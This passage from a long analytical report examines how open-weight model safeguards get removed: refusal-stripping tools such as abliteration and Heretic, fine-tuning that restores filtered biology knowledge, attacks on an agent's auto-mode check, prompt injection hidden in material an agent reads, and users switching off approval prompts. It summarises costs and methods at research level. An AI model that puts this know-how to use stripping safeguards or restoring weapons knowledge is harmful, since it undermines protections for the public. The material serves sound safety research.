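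The AI safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past auto mode's check. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of these attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with the check off, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

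Users also have less say over an automated check than over a prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, found that people often have to choose between constantly approving actions and relying on a model whose decisions they can barely influence. Such a model can also misjudge what the user meant, particularly when the instruction was ambiguous.

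Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise agents but do it differently. In its February study, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns (a turn is the work done between user messages) and experienced users in about 9%. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and the next was that the agent was slow or doing too much, so these interruptions were largely meant to get better work from the agent. They show that people are watching, but an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

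Making mistakes reversible would reduce the need to catch them in time. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, the agents did as well as before and interrupted their users less. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the method works only for changes that can be reversed. Reading a password can't be undone, so the system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

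## Weapons knowledge filtered out of training data

Some developers try to filter knowledge of biological weapons out of a chatbot's training data. Few users want this safeguard removed, since very few would notice that the chatbot knew little about the subject, whereas almost everyone who uses a software agent runs into its approval prompts. Unlike refusals, which only conceal what a model knows, effective filtering keeps the model from learning it, so undoing the safeguard takes more than a few minutes with an automated tool.

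### What refusals leave in place

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes to measure how much knowledge the refusals concealed. Before and after, they recorded how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how it scored on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed the Llama models' WMDP scores.

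Those scores rose with size, from about 55% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for one with 405 billion, so removing refusals exposes more knowledge in a larger model. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied compliance by knowledge to estimate dangerous capability. They call the difference in this estimate between the original and modified models the safety gap, and it widened with size in both families. The estimate is rough because a model that does well on harmless questions may still give poor instructions for something dangerous. Both families are also now old. Still, the result makes bundled removal more worrying in large models.

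### How filtering held up in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could prevent this. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing several terms from a list of technical vocabulary, about 8% to 9% of all documents. A milder version used a second program late in training to keep harmless documents that the strictest filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

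The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder form of the biology test, which hides the answer options. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and common sense. But the filter also removed a lot of harmless biology, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this could have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of training (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters) on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Safeguards added after the main phase of training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid an alternative safeguard. A hobbyist who fine-tunes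 a filtered model for another purpose is therefore unlikely to restore weapons knowledge by accident.

The filtered models could still answer well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous biology prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. This is a serious weakness now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. But experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that more knowledgeable models do too. If so, a filtered model would still be less useful than an unfiltered one with the same search tool, but they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

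O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that 10,000 steps is enough, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect suitable data to be the bigger obstacle, since WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, which are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

*Deep Ignorance* used small experimental models. In the same month, August 2025, OpenAI published a test of gpt-oss-120b, a model meant for public use. Before releasing it, OpenAI's researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which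 cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology, with access to a web browser.

That version did slightly better than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either. Wallace and colleagues found that the modified model was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models.

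OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. But the comparison with other open-weight models was, if anything, biased against gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the others the same extra training. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

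The study's results on filtering were less encouraging. OpenAI had cut several collections of biology data roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had been trained without that cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a fact from half as many documents but not from none. Readers can therefore learn very little from the word "filtered" in a model's documentation unless the developer says how much data was removed. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often leave this out.

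### What open models have known since then

OpenAI's reassurance depended partly on what other models could do in mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. On a test of 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% is better than the median expert's on questions in their own field. Answering questions is much easier than doing the laboratory work, but these scores make it hard to argue that open-weight models lack the relevant knowledge.

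Most of the models will also share this knowledge. Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk biology requests that a model serving the general public should refuse. Muse Glimmer, Beam and gpt-oss-120b each refused more than 60% of the requests, and none of the other ten models refused more than 36%. Users of those ten often have no refusal to remove, as is the case with GLM-5.2 and hacking requests.

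Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. Each had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that because it had no comparison group working without a model. With ten people per model, it could also easily miss a rare success, which is the outcome people fear.

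Reflection AI says it filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of Beam's training data, and that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. This suggests that Beam had no dedicated filter for weapons knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that filtering can be expensive, make mistakes and lower the quality of the data, so developers may hesitate to add such a filter.

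Reflection AI judged Beam's biological risk by how much it added beyond the open-weight models already available, and OpenAI gave the same comparison more weight than it had for earlier releases. This is a sensible way to assess a single release, but over many releases it allows the accepted level of risk to rise, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. It also weakens a developer's reason to filter strictly, since people can get the same knowledge from another model.

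### Safeguards designed to survive modification

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise form of filtering that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one 7,000th of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models were ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models treated with a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after a model has acquired it. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite the concern that a model might need to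 know about a subject to recognise it.

Some biologists have good reasons to want the missing knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models to store sensitive knowledge, such as virology, in separate modules that a developer can remove. A company could publish the model without a module and let approved users, such as these biologists, work with the complete version. In their tests, removing a module disabled the targeted ability and left the rest intact, and the ability was harder to recover than after unlearning.

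Maiwald and colleagues got a more discouraging result with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave, and the loss was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. For now, the main weakness of filtering is that most of the relevant sequences are public.

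If a lack of data keeps people from restoring filtered knowledge, restricting access to that data makes sense. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much it could contribute to dangerous abilities, with controls on newly created data. These controls could help with future discoveries but would do much less about data people have already copied.

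Safeguards added after the main phase of training have done worse. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested models designed to withstand malicious fine-tuning. Instead of fine-tuning the models, they used two easier, well-known methods, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from under 10% to between 16% and 96%. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests covering 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, is meant to make such failures easier to find. It describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, because researchers have each chosen their own attacks and measures.

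Strict filtering should be less vulnerable to methods like those Kuo and colleagues used, since suppressing a model's refusals can't reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* partly supports this, although one attack on the models' internal processing worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions.

### Whether anyone has restored the knowledge

The documented cases come from researchers testing the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models and then withheld both the models and the filtered data. They cite an earlier team that improved some risky abilities of Evo 2, an open genome model, by training it on viral genomes that its developers had left out. OpenAI kept its modified versions of gpt-oss private.

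Nobody seems to have systematically counted attempts to restore this knowledge, whether by hobbyists or anyone else. The surveys of uncensored models covered versions with fewer refusals, which is a different change. Even a thorough search of the public hubs would miss the most important cases, because anyone who restored the knowledge to build a weapon would have good reason not to upload the result. The time until someone first removes this safeguard could therefore remain unknown.

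Some people do want information about weapons, but it is easier to look for it in an uncensored model, as the pro-ISIS chat room member in NPR's report claimed to have done.

### Cost, demand or time

No restored model is widely known, and the cost of computing can't explain why. Undoing the filters in these studies would cost tens of dollars, less than many hobbyists spend on a graphics card. The need for data and expertise is a better explanation for language models, because someone has to find material on a dangerous subject and be able to recognise that it is accurate. This is a poor explanation for protein models, because their missing data is mostly public.

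Low demand is also a plausible explanation. Someone who wants a model for role-play or programming gains nothing from advanced virology. Some users restored the sexual content that Stability AI had filtered out of Stable Diffusion 2.0, so a community can undo this kind of safeguard when enough people care. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demand, because sexual images are also far easier to collect than reliable information about weapons.

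Time alone is not a convincing reason, because *Deep Ignorance* and gpt-oss both appeared 16 months ago and hobbyists have published thousands of uncensored models since then. The larger problem is that strict filtering has hardly been tried on a model people would want to modify. The *Deep Ignorance* models are weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and the researchers published the unfiltered version alongside them. The cut in gpt-oss's biology data made little difference, and Beam apparently had no dedicated filter.

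Anyone who wants this knowledge can therefore choose another model instead of restoring a filtered one. Most people who wanted sexual images did the same by staying with Stable Diffusion 1.5. This seems the best explanation so far for why the safeguard has survived, so its survival is weak evidence about demand. A proper test would need a popular, highly capable open-weight model with strict filtering and no unfiltered equivalent.

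### One group is enough

For most of the safeguards people have removed, the harm depends largely on how many people use the modified model. Filtering out biological weapons knowledge is different because it guards against enormous harm that one capable and determined group could cause. A single download by such a group would matter more than a million downloads by people writing stories, so this safeguard could fail disastrously while demand for removing it was still close to zero.

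A group able to restore the knowledge might hardly need it, because finding the right data and checking the results would probably require biologists, who could answer many of the questions themselves. A model also can't supply materials, equipment or practical laboratory skill. These barriers probably protect the public more than any filter does at present.

However, the people who restore a model may not be the people who misuse it. A team with the necessary expertise could publish a restored version for research, or because it believes all knowledge should be free, and a group without that expertise could then download it. Filtering would prevent this only if the dangerous data stayed hard to obtain and the developers of nearly all the most capable open-weight models filtered strictly.

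## Whether demand predicts which safeguards go next

Strict filters on weapons knowledge seem to have survived so far. This is consistent with the idea that demand decides what a community removes, but also with explanations that have little to do with demand. Comparing all eight cases partly separates these explanations.

### The eight cases side by side

The most precise date for the removal of refusal training comes from a company blog. Engenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026 and that another team had removed the model's refusals two days later. The source is weak, but the interval is close to the three days it took for GLM-5.3.

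| Safeguard | Who wanted it gone | Cost of removal | Time to first removal | Spread | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | People who wanted sexual images, and others annoyed by false alarms | A few seconds' work | At most 9 days | Most early forks seem to have dropped it | Stability AI filtered the training data for version 2.0, and many users stayed with 1.x |
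| Missing sexual content, and limits on depicting real people (Civitai) | Buyers and makers of adapters | About $6 for an average NSFW bounty | At most about 5 months for Flux | 14.9 million downloads of "Celebrity" models | Civitai banned models of real people, but many copies survived elsewhere |
| Filters on hosted story and chat services | Writers and role-players | Users could not remove them, only leave | 51 days until NovelAI opened as a replacement | Over 10,000 NovelAI subscribers in about 3 months | Role-play became about half of open-model text on OpenRouter in 2025 |
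| Refusal training in chat models | Writers, programmers, opponents of any restriction, some criminals | Under $200 in 2024, and minutes with later tools | 2 days for Qwen3.8 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies by March 2026 | The supply kept growing |
| Chinese political restrictions in DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity, for its own product | Training on answers to 40,000 prompts | About a month | 57,030 downloads a month in late 2025, with little home use | DeepSeek's next version of R1 was stricter in Chinese |
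| GLM-5.3's refusals on hacking | Security professionals and criminals, in unknown proportions | About $1,200 to $4,400 | At most 3 days | Unknown | Hugging Face took down one version and left others |
| Approval prompts on software agents | People who wanted to save time | One setting | None, because developers include the option | A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 began without prompts | Automated checks replaced many prompts |
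| Weapons knowledge filtered out of training data | Very few people | Under $100 of computing, plus data and expertise | No known public case in a language model | None known | Developers have hardly tried strict filtering on popular models |

How easy a safeguard is to remove seems to explain how soon it was first removed better than demand does. Users could switch off the image filter and the approval prompts from the start. The slower changes took more work, since Perplexity had to assemble training data and NovelAI had to build a whole service. NovelAI's customers were willing to pay every month, so the delay doesn't mean that they cared less.

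Demand is a better guide to how widely a modified model spreads than to which safeguards go next. Sexual images and fiction attracted large audiences, while R1 1776, Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1, offered most home users little they wanted. But R1 1776 was also far too large for their computers, so even this contrast does not isolate the effect of demand.

The times also measure different things. Some are only upper limits, and NovelAI's is the time it took to launch a competitor. Tools improved between 2022 and 2026, so later removals would have been faster even if demand had stayed the same. More importantly, most of these cases attracted attention because people had removed a safeguard. Researchers have little reason to study one that everybody left alone, so the table probably makes safeguards look more fragile than they are.

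### One maker and many users

A safeguard is first removed when just one person is willing and able to publish a version without it. To use invented numbers, suppose each of N people independently has a 0.1% chance per day of publishing such a version. The chance that at least one does so on a given day is 1 − 0.999^N. With 1,000 people, that is 63%, so the safeguard will probably not last a day. With 10 people, it is about 1%, and the average wait is about 100 days. If a new tool makes each of the 10 people ten times as likely to publish, the average wait falls to about 10 days.

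A hundred people without the tool would also take about 10 days on average, so the date of a first removal can't show whether many people found the work hard or a few found it easy. A single date also depends heavily on chance. With 10 people and no tool, there is roughly a one in ten chance that somebody publishes within 11 days, and the same chance that nobody does for 230 days.

Real makers differ in skill and motivation, which further weakens the link with demand. One enthusiast with a 50% chance of publishing on any given day would bring the average wait down to two days even if nobody else were interested. Uncensored models come disproportionately from a few very active accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. This protects a model only until someone else publishes a copy without the safeguards.

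The first version of a model to remove a safeguard may give people little reason to use it, but it counts as a first removal just as much as one that millions adopt. Jack Morris, a doctoral student and Meta researcher, published a version of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, that answered more freely, according to VentureBeat. But Morris had turned it back into a base model, which also removed its "reasoning" behaviour. Someone who wanted a capable assistant with fewer refusals would have lost part of what made the original useful.

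### What drives adoption on Hugging Face

Most models attract hardly any users, whether or not they have safeguards. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tunes. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of about 714,000 models accounting for 80%. An uncensored version that nobody uses therefore doesn't by itself show that people were content with the original's refusals.

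Hardware and file formats affect which models people adopt. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had about 20 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million, because a few very large models raise the average. Most downloads are of models that need little computing power. The share of downloads going to compressed models rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, and three groups that mainly repackage models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. These patterns among popular models don't prove that compression makes a model popular, but they suggest that an uncensored model will spread further if someone makes it easy to run.

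Families of models tend to grow slowly, then quickly, and then level off. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found this S-shaped pattern in the ten largest families among 1.86 million models. Bhandari and colleagues tried to predict such growth with a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. It gives the number of fine-tunes *t* months after release as

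e^(λ × Φ((ln *t* − μ) / σ)) − 1

λ represents the model's appeal, μ is how soon interest arrives, and σ is how long it lasts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The total number of fine-tunes therefore approaches e^λ − 1, which is about 19 if λ is 3 and 147 if λ is 5.

The formula fitted most models reasonably well but produced absurd values for some that had sudden jumps in popularity. Using it on 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. But Lambert and Brand put its total at 24.8 million in May 2026, about 16 months after release. The two teams may have counted differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. Forecasts of safeguard removal would face the same difficulty, because a new tool can cause the kind of sudden jump that a smooth curve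 misses.

Forecasting is harder still before a release, when there are no downloads to extrapolate from. In *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's daily "likes" during ten-day periods when it was trending on Hugging Face. They used its developer, its size, whether users had to accept terms before downloading it, and the histories of similar models. When they also had the first five days of data, their average error over the next five was about 16% lower than the best rival method's.

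The study's forecasts were lower and less certain for models that required users to accept terms, but this doesn't establish that the terms deterred users. The study covered only 12 models. All five that required acceptance came from Google or Meta, and none of the other seven did, so the data can't separate the effect of the terms from that of the developer. All 12 had also been popular enough to trend, so the study doesn't show that the method can identify failures.

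### Demand against its rivals

Tools that make safeguards easy to remove, such as Heretic, are the best explanation for sudden increases in the supply of uncensored models, but they don't explain all of its growth. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, before Heretic existed. Some of that increase must reflect the growth of Hugging Face, because people were publishing more models of every kind.

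The popularity of a base model explains much of how often people modify it, but it doesn't seem to fully explain how often they uncensor it. Chinese models seem to make up a smaller share of uncensored versions than of all modified versions. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new fine-tunes and adapters in February 2026 were based on Chinese models. In the data from 10a Labs, the Chinese share of new uncensored repositories stayed between 43% and 51% from mid-2025 to early March 2026. If both figures are right, people made uncensored versions of Western models two to three times as often as of Chinese ones, relative to how often they modified each.

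Demand could explain this difference, since people have less reason to uncensor a model that rarely refuses. But the two datasets are not fully comparable. 10a Labs included repackaged copies, which Lambert and Brand left out, and older Western models may have accumulated more of them. A few prolific makers could also shift the result. One of the busiest users of Heretic chose Western models 83% of the time, and another leading maker 69%. The comparison is therefore suggestive at most, but repeating it with matched data would be an easy way to test whether demand explains the difference.

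Developers sometimes loosen safeguards themselves or ship weak ones, as Stability AI and Z.ai did, possibly because of demand. But annoying safeguards don't always drive users away. Within days of the gpt-oss release, the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that many people were complaining about its safety mechanisms. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, still became one of the most successful open-weight releases. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. On this comparison, gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads after a week and 20 times as many after 180 days. OpenAI's name and the model's abilities surely helped, and some of those who downloaded it may have removed its refusals. But angry comments at a release don't necessarily mean that the model will fail unless it refuses less.

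Some restrictions disappear with little sign that anyone wanted them gone. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of about 320,000 models with those of the models they came from, and found that 15% had a different licence. The licence for Google's Gemma forbids sexually explicit content and requires people to pass its terms on. When makers of modified versions listed a different licence, they most often chose one of two permissive licences that don't forbid such content.

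Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would explain the pattern equally well. About 30% of modified models have descriptions that appear to be written by software, and a hurried maker might also accept whatever licence a template supplies. Changing the licence label doesn't necessarily cancel Google's terms, but later users may never learn of them. Stable Diffusion's watermark disappeared from some forks in much the same way.

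### What a fair forecast would need

A fair test of whether demand predicts removals must measure demand before the model is released. Otherwise, a researcher who already knows which safeguards people removed can always find complaints to explain it. The developer of an earlier model could record how often users run into each kind of refusal, and how often they then rephrase the request or give up. Surveys could cover people who run models at home. Public requests would be a poor measure wherever the rules discourage people from asking, as they did with Civitai's bounties for models of real people.

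How hard a safeguard is to remove also needs to be measured before release, separately from demand. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at West Point, recommends that developers test whether open-weight models can resist abliteration before publishing them. It says that hundreds of public benchmarks measure what models can do, but there is almost no systematic measurement of whether they are safe. If the results of such tests were published, forecasters could compare safeguards that are about equally hard to remove.

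Forecasters would also need a fixed list of safeguards that includes the ones likely to survive. For an agent, the list might contain routine approval prompts, warnings before deleting critical folders, spending limits and activity logs. For a chat model, it would contain refusals by subject. If researchers list safeguards only after someone has removed them, they can't calculate how often safeguards last.

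Testing whether demand predicts which safeguards go next requires reliable removal dates, which Hugging Face's records don't always provide. Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and assigned that date to every older model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* dates the first 36 uncensored models to that day. Several of the 36, such as GPT-J, also had no refusals to remove.

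How researchers define and count uncensored models matters just as much. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 872 new ones in March 2025, almost ten times the monthly average of 89 that 10a Labs found for a period including that month. The two studies identified uncensored models differently, and 10a Labs counted only original models. A forecast could look excellent or terrible depending on the count, so researchers would have to choose one in advance.

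*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) also found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about which model they came from. Researchers can infer some of these relationships by comparing parameters, but the method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which is often false when makers delete models or keep them private. Daily copies of the hub's records would preserve some evidence, and testing each model's behaviour would catch versions with misleading labels, but neither would detect someone switching off an external filter at home.

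Researchers could then check each safeguard at fixed times after release, such as 7, 30, 90 and 365 days. They would record whether a public version of the model without it existed and how many people used one. They would count a safeguard still in place at the last check as having lasted at least that long. Measuring demand would improve the forecast only if it predicted removals better than two simpler assumptions, that the safeguards that take the least work to remove go first and that the most popular models lose their safeguards soonest.

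No one seems to have published a test of whether demand predicts which safeguards communities remove next. Zhou and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues forecast general adoption, while 10a Labs and Sokhansanj described uncensored models after they had appeared. All the parts of a test exist in some form, but nobody has combined them. Claims either way therefore rest on explanations people came up with after the removals.

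### Whether bundled removal makes the order irrelevant

One could object that such a forecast would be pointless for refusals. If a single edit suppresses them all, restrictions on rude jokes and chemical weapons disappear together, however different the demand for removing each, and a list of refusals by subject would show the same outcome for every entry.

This is largely correct about first removals, and it matters most for the gravest dangers, where one working copy is enough.

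But abliteration doesn't restore data filtered out of training or remove approval prompts, so the order of removal still matters between kinds of safeguard, even if it often doesn't within refusal training. Demand also affects how many people use the modified model, and therefore how much harm common abuses such as scams cause.

Removing all refusals together is also partly a choice, as Perplexity showed when it changed R1 selectively. If selective tools became as easy to use as Heretic, the refusals people kept would be much better evidence of what they wanted than any current data. For now, a developer can reduce demand for removing every refusal by correcting the ones that annoy people for no good reason. Someone would probably still publish an uncensored version on principle, but it might have fewer users.

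### What to expect from future models

These expectations are conditional, and the evidence for some is weak. The safest expectation is that a popular open-weight model relying on today's kind of refusal training will have a public uncensored version within about a week. If several popular models each went a month without a working uncensored version, this expectation would be wrong because defences had improved. If it proves correct, that would be little evidence about demand, because a few makers with good tools could produce these versions. External filters should be removed at least as quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes them as trivial to disable.

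The most direct test of demand is to compare two models that are about equally capable, popular and easy to modify. The one that refuses more harmless requests should lose a larger share of its users to uncensored versions. If the shares were similar across several such pairs, over-refusal would matter much less than its critics believe, and habit or principle would better explain why users switch.

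Training-data filters should last longest where few users want the knowledge they remove. A strict filter on virology might last for years, especially while unfiltered models of similar quality are available. A strict filter on hacking would probably fail sooner, because programmers and security professionals need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between harmful and useful abilities as an unsolved problem for filtering. If a leading model with a strict hacking filter had no good unfiltered rival and still went a year without a popular restored version, the cost of restoring the knowledge would be a stronger barrier than assumed here. If a model with restored virology knowledge became widely used, that would show that demand for the knowledge is higher than it now appears.

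Users of software agents will probably remove the safeguards that interrupt them most. Routine approval prompts will likely go first, followed by isolation when it blocks legitimate work. Activity logs will likely last because they rarely interfere with work. Spending limits are harder to predict, since a limit that seems generous for a short task could stop a long one halfway. If users turned off logs or rare warnings about serious damage as often as routine prompts, and all were equally easy to turn off, interruption would not be the main reason users remove safeguards.

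As agents take on longer tasks, a mistaken refusal will waste more work. That should increase demand for uncensored models among people with no interest in forbidden subjects, such as those who process large numbers of documents. Applications built for this kind of work should then make up a larger share of the applications that use uncensored models. If that share stayed flat while ordinary agents became much more common, people would presumably be handling refusals in other ways, perhaps by switching to a second model.

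The largest models may follow a different course because few people can run them at home. Hobbyists or companies will still remove their refusals quickly, but most people will probably use the results through paid services. Abliteration is one early example, and Venice.ai, which sells access to a GLM model uncensored with Heretic, is another. Legal and financial pressure should lead such companies to keep restrictions on the most clearly illegal content, even when customers would pay to have them removed. This prediction would be wrong if well-known services dropped those restrictions without consequences, or if compression improved so much that most people could run the largest models themselves.
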